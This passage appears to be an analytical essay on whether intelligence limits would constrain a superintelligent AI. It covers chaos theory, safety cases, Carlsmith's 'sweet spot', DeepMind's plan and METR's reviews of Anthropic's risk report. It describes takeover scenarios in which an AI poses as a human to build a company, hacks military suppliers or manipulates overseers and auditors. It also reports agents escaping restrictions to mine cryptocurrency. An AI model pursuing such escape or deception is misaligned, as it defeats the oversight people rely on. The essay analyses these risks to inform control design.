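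An ideal agent called AIXI has been described as the theoretical maximum of intelligence. It considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer could represent, and gives simpler ones more weight at the start. It adjusts the weights after each observation and chooses the actions with the best expected results over time. No agent can do better on average across all these possible worlds when simpler ones count for more. But AIXI has to learn by observation, and another agent might beat it in a particular world. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so any real superintelligence would fall short of it.

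This suggests a way to test Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict practically the same motion for an apple, and an ordinary camera couldn't detect the difference. Even AIXI could choose between them only by comparing their simplicity or using other evidence. A superintelligence might well think of relativity as one possibility, but it couldn't learn from a few frames of video that relativity was true.

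### Experiments and dispersed knowledge

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. He fully expects people to build machines that do this better than humans, probably within ten years, but he doubts how far that ability goes when data are missing. He says Aristotle was surely more intelligent than him but would do worse in a modern biology exam. He also doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would grow up to invent all of modern science.

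*It's Time* accepts this but points out that a superintelligence would start with much of what humanity has written down. Some important discoveries came from connecting ideas in different fields. Darwin's theory took shape after he read Malthus on population, and Google's method of ranking web pages treats links like academic citations. An AI that knew the whole literature could search for such connections systematically. This answers the example of Aristotle's pupil well but is a weaker answer to Ball's larger point, because a promising connection remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

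Ball adds that some processes have no shortcuts, which the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes would be in fifty years faster than by waiting to see. For the same reason, businesses and laboratories learn by trying things. Ball has therefore promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. These would speed up science, but they would also loosen the limit his argument depends on, which is how fast an intelligence can learn by experiment.

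His last point is that much knowledge isn't on the internet. Some of the chipmaker TSMC's knowledge is secret under Taiwanese law, and some exists only in how its employees work together, so no single person could write it down. *It's Time* replies that people steal secrets all the time. It says at least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and that in 2025 TSMC caught nine engineers who had taken over 1,000 photographs of confidential process diagrams.

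An AI could steal TSMC's secrets, but stolen diagrams wouldn't teach it the skills that TSMC's staff share and use to run the factory. That would be a serious problem for an AI that wanted to make its own advanced chips, but not for one that only wanted to use chips TSMC had already made.

### Chaos, prediction and steering

The best-defined limit on prediction comes from chaos theory. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so approximate knowledge of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at that place.

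The mathematics is discouraging for anyone who hopes to overcome chaos with better instruments. If errors double every T days, measuring the starting conditions k times as accurately extends the forecast by

T × log₂ k

days. Suppose errors double every two days. A thousandfold improvement makes up for about ten doublings, so it buys about 20 more days. A millionfold improvement buys about 40. Greater intelligence can't remove this difficulty, and quantum uncertainty eventually prevents any further improvement in the measurements.

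According to Heninger and Johnson, a superintelligence might still predict the averages of a chaotic system well, as climate scientists do, and find patterns people have missed. But in some systems the averages also change chaotically. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, it would be harder to manipulate people precisely over the long term.

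Several readers replied that controlling a system is different from predicting it. People can build houses that keep them warm all winter without being able to forecast the winter's weather. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where she can direct it. Similarly, an AI that wanted a lake in a particular valley on Ball's planet could dam the valley instead of predicting where the water would go.

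Steering a chaotic system can be much easier than forecasting it. If errors double every two days, they grow by about 41% a day. An AI that measured the error once a day and corrected half of it would leave about 71% of the previous day's error, so the error would keep shrinking. The AI could keep the system near its target for years, even if it couldn't predict what the system would do a few months after being left alone.

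But this works only with repeated access to the system. One reader notes that a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. Another points out that other agents, even less intelligent ones, can cancel an intervention if they react faster. Chaos is therefore a much greater obstacle to a plan in which one act sets off a long series of exactly predicted events than to a plan the AI can adjust as it goes.

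A confined AI that can send only one message and never learns its effect has to predict how people will respond. One that can converse for weeks can try something, watch the response and try again, as ordinary con artists do. Restricting the feedback an AI receives may therefore matter as much as restricting what it can send.

### Whether being better than people is enough

Ball thinks a superintelligence that wanted to take over the world would fail even if its developers had imposed no safeguards. It would need capital, have to deal with complex systems it couldn't predict, lack hidden knowledge, and run into many procedures that involve human oversight. He relies on the combination of these obstacles rather than on any one of them.

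Combining obstacles helps only if each is a real obstacle to the AI in question. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of getting past each of the four, it would get past all of them about 6% of the time. With a 90% chance for each, that rises to about 66%. The obstacles probably aren't independent either, since an AI with money could buy information and hire people to help it.

*It's Time* argues that much weaker systems have already overcome some of the obstacles to an AI gaining power. It reports that in March 2026 an agent called ROME, developed by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, escaped its restrictions during training and used off-limits computers to mine cryptocurrency. Another agent, Truth Terminal, acquired over $1 million in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. These cases make it hard to argue that an AI couldn't raise any money, though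 acquiring a million dollars is far from taking over the world.

The general reply to Ball is that an AI doesn't have to predict complex systems perfectly or know every secret. It only has to handle such difficulties better than people do, which a superintelligence would by definition. This is a strong reply to anyone who argues that we would be safe because a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent. Still, being better isn't always enough. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. How much more skilled an AI would have to be to overcome that advantage depends on the particular skills and defences involved.

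### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

Some critics think people would have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from public statements. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers, though he has since warned about existential danger himself.

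Swoboda and colleagues identify five checkpoints at which people could intervene:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence
- keeping control of the resources it needs
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy
- denying it access to weapons of mass destruction
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat

They see the decision to build a superintelligence as the only promising point of control. They read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as including superhuman planning, persuasion and manipulation. They conclude that such an AI could probably make money on the financial markets, sway public opinion and hack into military networks. It could also copy itself to so many places that shutting it down would be nearly impossible.

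This is a fairly clear case of what Davis and Ball complain about. The definition supports the claim that the AI would be a better hacker than any person, but it doesn't follow that the AI could get into a weapons system with no network connection, since that also depends on the system. But Schmidt's question rests on an equally large assumption, that a hostile AI would reveal itself while people could still respond.

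Swoboda and colleagues are more careful about the decision to build, which works as a checkpoint only if people can recognise that they are about to create something dangerous and can agree not to. Both are doubtful. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, methods for examining a model's internal workings can give misleading explanations, and competition encourages companies to play down the danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. Anthropic later decided to delay a training run by six weeks, which weakens this evidence a little, but a short delay at one company is far from a general agreement.

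### Theorems, proteins and power stations

AI results from 2026 give some idea of where the limits lie. Progress in mathematics has been remarkable. Besides the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with proofs that a computer can check.

Results in biology are impressive but less overwhelming. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with some help from specialised models. About 11% of the designs bound to their target molecules, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

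The 11% success rate supports Ball's view that good predictions still need experiments. The AI can still usually produce a working design if a laboratory tests enough of them. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one that does. The low success rate therefore makes the work slower and more expensive. It also means somebody has to make and test the proteins, which gives people an opportunity to refuse.

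An AI can have a proof checked entirely on a computer. It can also look for security flaws this way, by testing attacks on its own copy of the software, whereas protein design requires physical experiments. Persuasion requires real people, but a conversation is much quicker and cheaper than a biology experiment. So the known limits seem to be weakest for the skills an AI would use to escape and strongest for those it would need to invent new physical technology. If so, the need for experiments is less likely to keep an AI contained than to stop it from developing nanotechnology overnight.

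Physical limits could also delay superintelligence. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens if software improves faster than people can build data centres and power supplies. In the example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and the available computing grows by about 28% a year. The result depends on how much computing exists when the software first becomes good enough for human-level AI:

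- With eight times the amount needed, hardware causes no delay.
- With twice the amount needed, superintelligence arrives about four years later than the software alone would allow.
- With three-quarters of the amount needed, human-level AI arrives about one year late and superintelligence about eight.

Burtsev chose these figures for illustration, and 28% is low by recent standards. Genewein and colleagues' estimates of hardware improvement and investment growth imply that computing power grows almost fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the four-year delay would disappear. The model also concerns when people could build and run a superintelligence, not what it could do afterwards. A shortage of electricity might give people several more years to prepare, but it wouldn't make the eventual system easier to control.

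### Danger without extreme ability

If a much more limited AI could overpower people, most of the dispute about omnipotence would be irrelevant. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the science and technology blog Nintil, explores this possibility by imagining an AI without the abilities that sceptics find hardest to believe. This AI has no advanced nanotechnology, doesn't repeatedly improve itself, makes no scientific discovery that radically increases its power, and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist.

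The AI can still do any cognitive task that some living person can do, but 100 times as fast. It also has a perfect memory and plans better than people do. Nintil compares it to a company the size of Google whose employees can read one another's thoughts, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than normal. Nintil concludes that such an organisation could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

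In one scenario, the AI pretends to be a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. It sets up a real company online and hires people to represent it when someone has to appear in person. The company builds robots, which eventually run the factories. Other scenarios involve breaking into military suppliers or using stolen information against important officials. Fraudsters, spies and ordinary businesses already do many of these things on a smaller scale.

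The essay deliberately assumes the worst about everything except the AI's ability. The AI's goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, and every safeguard has failed. The scenarios are therefore not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but they make it hard to maintain that only a nearly omnipotent AI could cause one.

Nintil also has doubts about the scenarios. The company's employees might tell people how fast their small firm was progressing, and an AI might need a lot of trial and error and help from human experts to develop good robots. Without nanotechnology, it would need either human cooperation or a large number of robots to gain a real advantage. These limits might not stop the AI, but they would make its plan slower and easier to notice.

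A slow plan can give investigators a much better chance of discovering what an AI is doing. If they have a 1% chance of discovering it each week, they would discover a three-month plan about 12% of the time and a three-year plan about 79% of the time.

How much ability an AI needs also depends on its surroundings. Nintil remarks that an AI in seventeenth-century London could do very little. Today it can rent computers, open accounts and hire people without meeting anyone, and in a world full of robots it might not have to build its own. So an AI of fixed ability could become more dangerous as the economy becomes more automated. Nintil therefore recommends making society more resilient, for example by improving the security of the large data centres that could house such an AI.

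### Which methods realism favours

Davis thinks Bostrom overlooked some simple precautions. For a robot that might want to preserve itself, he proposes an internal device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a certain signal. The robot couldn't reach the device or find out exactly how it worked. He says this is "very easily done, since we are building them". He would also leave the power grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well, and protect those programs from AI much as they would be protected from human saboteurs.

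Davis's device might work well in a robot that carries its own computer, but an AI that ran in several data centres would need one in each. The device relies on a real limit, since intelligence alone doesn't let a robot reach a sealed compartment. It doesn't protect against an AI that persuades the operator that nothing is wrong. Protecting conventional programs is also harder than he suggests if AIs are much better than human saboteurs at finding flaws in them.

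Limits on a superintelligent AI's abilities would help some control methods more than others. They would help methods that require slow physical steps before the AI can act, keep important secrets off networks, or deny the AI information about the effects of its actions. They would do little for safeguards that depend on the AI failing to find a software flaw or win a person's trust. Someone who assumed the AI was omnipotent would reject all these methods.

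Assumptions about AI's power also affect how much room for error people expect to have. Ball expects people to "muddle through" alignment with gradual improvements and never completely solve it. *It's Time* replies that this works only as long as people can recover from their failures. They could always try again if Ball is right that no AI could take over, but if he is wrong, they face the problem Carlsmith describes, of having no room for mistakes.

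People who agree that intelligence has limits can still disagree about policy. Ball opposes pauses and bans on AI development, though he thinks malicious use of AI could be catastrophic. Davis did not object to rules that would halt research far short of human-level intelligence, because something can always go wrong and a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that controlled its own off switch.

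## Control plans tied to a stated level of ability

Developers who don't assume that an AI is all-powerful still have to assume something about what it can do. Some researchers state that assumption as a limit on the AI's abilities and design their control plan to work up to that limit. Developers can then compare the AI with the limit and replace the plan before the AI exceeds it.

### Four kinds of safety case

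A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Several British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). There, a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below some limit, such as 0.1%. They describe four kinds of argument and illustrate them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond.

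| Kind | What the developer argues | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | The robber is an infant |
| Control | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe with the present safeguards around it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | The robber doesn't steal |
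| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the AI is safe | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure |

To argue that an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer needs a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The team lists ways the AI could cause one if it were unrestricted, then designs harmless "proxy tasks" that the AI would have to master first. For example, an AI that can't open an account on an online job marketplace probably can't support itself on the internet. The developer also trains the AI on human demonstrations of these tasks, in case it is hiding its skill or nobody has found the right prompt. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability.

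This evidence has gaps. A very advanced AI might resist the training, users might later give it better tools, and the red team might overlook a strategy. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing the AI on easier versions of each task.

The inability argument is the first of the four to stop working as AI improves. Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money to keep copying itself across the internet. In 2024, they thought that existing AIs seemed unable to escape to an unmonitored server. By 2026, agents had escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, so developers can no longer say this about AI in general.

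A control argument lasts longer because the AI also has to defeat the safeguards, but it depends on how well a red team can attack them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies safety cases to AIs that might manipulate people, points out that the red team's best attack has to be at least as good as the AI's. That claim becomes hard to justify once the AI is about as skilled as human experts.

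A trustworthiness argument has no built-in upper limit on ability, but it requires evidence about how the AI will behave when it could do harm. Clymer and colleagues expect that getting this evidence will take fundamental research advances, for much the same reasons Carlsmith gives in his four steps. Deference comes last because the AI advisers must be trustworthy and at least as good as people at judging safety, which rules out weak AIs.

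Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody restrained it, a 20% chance that such an AI could also get past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that it would try. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which is right at the limit. Now suppose a successor is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the chance that it tries is still 5%, the risk rises to 4.5%. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, developers would have to reduce the chance that the AI tries to about 0.11%. Safety would then depend almost entirely on the AI's motives, and developers might need AI advisers to tell them whether the chance was that low.

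Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and how well they would work for very powerful AIs. None gets the top rating on all three. They also recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", and that auditors keep checking whether the original argument still holds. Continued checks are sensible because users can find new ways to misuse an AI, and the AI may learn new skills after its approval.

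### Strong enough to help, too weak to take over

Carlsmith also wants to match methods to levels of ability, but he considers the help AIs can give as well as the damage they can do. His series of essays on the alignment problem describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs can contribute a great deal to safety work but people's countermeasures would still stop them from taking over the world. He thinks this is an especially important place to slow down and use AIs for safety work.

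The upper edge of the sweet spot depends on the countermeasures as well as the AI. If AIs help people secure their computers, a slightly stronger AI becomes safe to use, and it can help improve security further. Carlsmith calls this the AI safety feedback loop. It competes with the capabilities feedback loop, in which AIs help build more capable AIs. His proposal works only if the safety loop stays ahead of the capabilities loop or people use the safety loop's results to restrain the capabilities loop.

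AIs in the sweet spot could monitor other AIs, forecast risks, strengthen computer security, help people coordinate, and do alignment research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, because these checks make it harder for a dishonest AI to pass off bad work as good. Developers could use the results to help safely automate research that is harder to evaluate.

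The proposal could fail if people don't get good work out of the AIs or don't recognise bad work. It could also fail if the AIs sabotage safety research while doing other work properly, or if they have better opportunities to seize power than anyone realised. Even without these problems, companies and governments may not give the work enough time or support.

The sweet spot helps explain why Carlsmith thinks limiting an AI's options suits earlier systems, while a superintelligence probably requires a mature science of motives. A weaker AI has fewer strategies, and if people can at least recognise all of them, Carlsmith says, the problem of superhuman strategies goes away. People would still need enough overseers who could act in time.

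Carlsmith's standard for success is less strict than Yudkowsky's. He wants people to be able to build superintelligent agents and safely get their main benefits, but he doesn't require a method that would stay safe at every level of ability. He also keeps two fallbacks open. People could use superintelligent agents only in restricted ways, or they could not build them and look for similar benefits elsewhere. Both would rely less on the science of motives, and the second wouldn't need it for superintelligent agents.

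### The assumptions behind DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind's plan is more exact about the level of AI ability it is meant for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) considers AIs that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for future work.

The plan has two lines of defence against an AI with bad goals. Developers first try to train the AI to have good goals, using other AIs to help judge its behaviour. In case that fails, they also monitor the AI and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. Shah and colleagues based their choice of methods on four assumptions. The first two columns of the table summarise their reasoning, and the third adds what would follow if each assumption were false.

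| Assumption | Effect on the plan | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability | AIs help to oversee other AIs | People may be able to do more of the oversight themselves |
| Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Developers favour methods they can quickly add to current training | Slower research with stronger guarantees might have been a better investment |
| AI research may speed itself up | AIs may have to do more of the safety work | People have more time to notice and fix problems |
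| Ability doesn't jump far when computing and research effort increase gradually | Developers test methods on current AIs and plan for the next few stages | Safeguards may face an AI far beyond any that developers tested them on |

A mistake about any of the first three assumptions would mostly waste effort. Powerful AI could also arrive before the plan is ready, but the assumption about 2030 is meant to guard against that. The plan's safety, however, depends on the assumption about jumps. Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

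Plans tied to a stated level of ability assume that ability won't jump between tests, but not that progress will be slow. Suppose developers run a full set of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the tests would be about seven months apart. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, they would be less than four months apart. The AI would change no more between tests than before, so the assumption could still be true. But developers would have half as long to fix any problems they found, and the plan could fail for lack of time.

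Shah and colleagues say their approach doesn't have to withstand an arbitrarily capable AI. Yudkowsky would consider that a flaw. They reply, in effect, that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. That is a good reason to use weaker methods now, but not to keep using them once AI exceeds the stated level.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers should plan for superintelligence at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They object to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

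Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that intelligence doesn't fit on a single scale. In their view, people are intelligent partly because they use tools, including AI, so AI isn't in any useful sense more intelligent than people who have its help. Better AI also makes those people more capable. Genewein and colleagues keep their human standard fixed by allowing their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010.

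The objection is a good reply to loose talk of machines that are "smarter than us", but it doesn't settle whether people could control such machines. Someone who plays chess with the help of a strong program is formidable mostly because of the program. The person adds little and may play worse by overruling it. People who rely on AI to keep up with AI also need helpers that reliably serve their interests, so the comparison assumes they have already solved part of the control problem.

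Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on aligning the model and on having a person approve every decision. They prefer methods between these extremes, many from ordinary engineering. Companies can audit and monitor their AIs, give them no more access than a task requires, verify important code mathematically, and make actions reversible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay and a book project, Narayanan predicts that specifying what AIs should do and controlling them will make up most of people's future work.

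These methods also depend on AI's level of ability, and two of the essay's predictions help specify that level. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, says these predictions are already false or soon will be.

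AI had made major progress in mathematics by late 2026, but that is weak evidence about either prediction, because a computer can check a proof at once, while an election gives one result after months of waiting. The wording of the predictions also makes them hard to refute. An AI that beat individual forecasters might still lose to a well-equipped team, and one that changed voters' opinions wouldn't necessarily be able to persuade them to hand over their savings. Both predictions are therefore better described as disputed than as refuted.

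The prediction about persuasion matters more for control. If it is wrong, an AI might talk an employee into giving it access or approving a harmful action. It could also mislead auditors, which would make audits less reliable. Limits on what any one employee can authorise would still help.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that control without alignment is enough and that people will adopt advanced AI slowly because they worry about safety. AI companies have not been slow to adopt it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Hospitals or courts may still be much more cautious, but AI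 that helps build its successors is one of the uses that worry Carlsmith most.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on any one model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the argument. By the same reasoning, an impressive model wouldn't refute it unless that model also defeated the ordinary controls they recommend or spread through the economy much faster than they expect.

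### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company combines several kinds of safety argument. It covers models up to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The previous rating, in February, was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

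Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which is close to an inability argument. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, which is an argument from trustworthiness. But if a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

METR, which tests what AI models can do, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods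 would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. The review is more credible because Anthropic allowed METR to publish such an unflattering assessment, though METR could judge only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to write down.

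In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR mostly accepted an argument from inability. This argument gives reassurance about the models of July 2026 but not about their successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had also relied partly on limited ability. If its models keep improving, Anthropic will need better evidence about their motives or its safeguards to keep the same rating.

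METR examined another part of the report in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this ability. A plan with a stated limit isn't much use if the developer and an outside expert can't agree on whether the AI has passed it.

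### Uneven skills and tests that are too easy

Such disagreements arise partly because an AI's ability varies from task to task. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects that last several weeks.

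A plan for "human-level AI" would be hard to apply to a model that is better than most experts at some parts of a job and worse at others. Carlsmith notes that even an AI short of superintelligence might find strategies that people can't recognise, because its abilities would be uneven. The sweet spot he describes, in which an AI is capable enough to help with safety but not to escape human control, may also be narrower than it sounds. An AI that can find flaws in security software is useful for safety, but it could exploit the same flaws to escape.

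Developers can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for separate skills. Clymer and colleagues do this with proxy tasks, each of which corresponds to a particular way of causing harm. An AI might then exceed the limit for hacking but not the one for persuasion, and its developers would know to keep it off vulnerable networks but could still let it talk to staff.

The tests also have to be hard enough to reveal the limits of a model's ability. METR's tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also become saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which means that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much better one was than another.

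A saturated test can therefore hide the kind of jump DeepMind's plan assumes won't happen. Anthropic lists sudden changes in ability at larger scale among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with hidden abilities and models that recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's discussion of a jump in ability between two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Such a jump shows why developers should leave a wide margin between the ability they measure and the ability their safeguards can handle. One jump doesn't refute Shah and colleagues, though, because they allow for fast progress if computing and research effort also grow quickly.

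Harder tests take time to build and help only for a while. METR partly made up for this with other evidence, including past trends and some information from Anthropic, which suggested that Mythos 5 was about as capable as the trend predicted. Such evidence is a reasonable substitute as long as the trend continues, but it would be least reliable during a jump in ability.

### How long the useful interval might last

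Carlsmith's proposal only works if AIs stay in the sweet spot long enough to do valuable safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on how quickly they might pass through it. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

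If the sweet spot would have lasted two years at the earlier rate, it would last one year at twice that rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate gives between eight and eighteen months. If AI causes most of the speed-up, the sweet spot could become even shorter as the models improve.

Faster research could also benefit safety, because the same AIs can do safety research. Thousands of capable AIs might achieve more in a year than people would in two. But some safety research involves waiting, for example to see how an AI behaves over months of use, and people have to evaluate the results. The shorter interval therefore does the most harm to work that AIs can't speed up. Waiting periods and caps on computing would lengthen the interval if developers applied them while the AIs were still in the sweet spot.

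Outside reviewers already struggle to keep up. METR's November review of the July models appeared sixteen weeks after the date it covered. At twice its earlier rate of progress, Anthropic would have advanced as much in those sixteen weeks as it used to in more than seven months. An inability argument could easily be out of date before anyone outside the company had finished checking it.

### Limits on the people who apply safeguards

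Critics of the idea of an all-powerful AI emphasise the practical obstacles it would face. The people guarding it face obstacles too, and some of their failures have nothing to do with the AI's ability. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. Anthropic took eleven months to discover and fix the gap.

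A safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong about the contractors' conversations during that time, even with perfect measurements of the models' abilities. The lapse concerned misuse by people, but a similar mistake could leave a monitoring system for hostile AIs switched off. Developers therefore need to check regularly that each safeguard is running, as well as whether it would work.

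Careful checking also takes time that companies may not want to spend. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could then slow down, review less, or let other AIs do more of the reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues found signs that people were reviewing less in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and reviewers made fewer comments per line.

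Competition makes it harder to choose the slower option. If thorough review makes every project take a fifth longer, a company does ten months' worth of work in a year and falls two months behind an equally skilled rival that skips it. If leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, that delay could erase most of a company's lead. The safeguards might still be well worth the delay to everyone else, but only the company would lose ground.

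Competition also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment of Anthropic's research speed, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, since faster rivals would also shorten the time available for safety work, but it means the public cannot judge for itself how close the models are to a given limit.

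If every company had to meet the same standards, none would fall behind its competitors by meeting them. Shah and colleagues call for broad agreement on standards partly to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". Such an agreement would need tests that companies can't easily game, and new tests as the old ones become saturated. It would also have to cover any developer close enough to the lead to gain from ignoring it.
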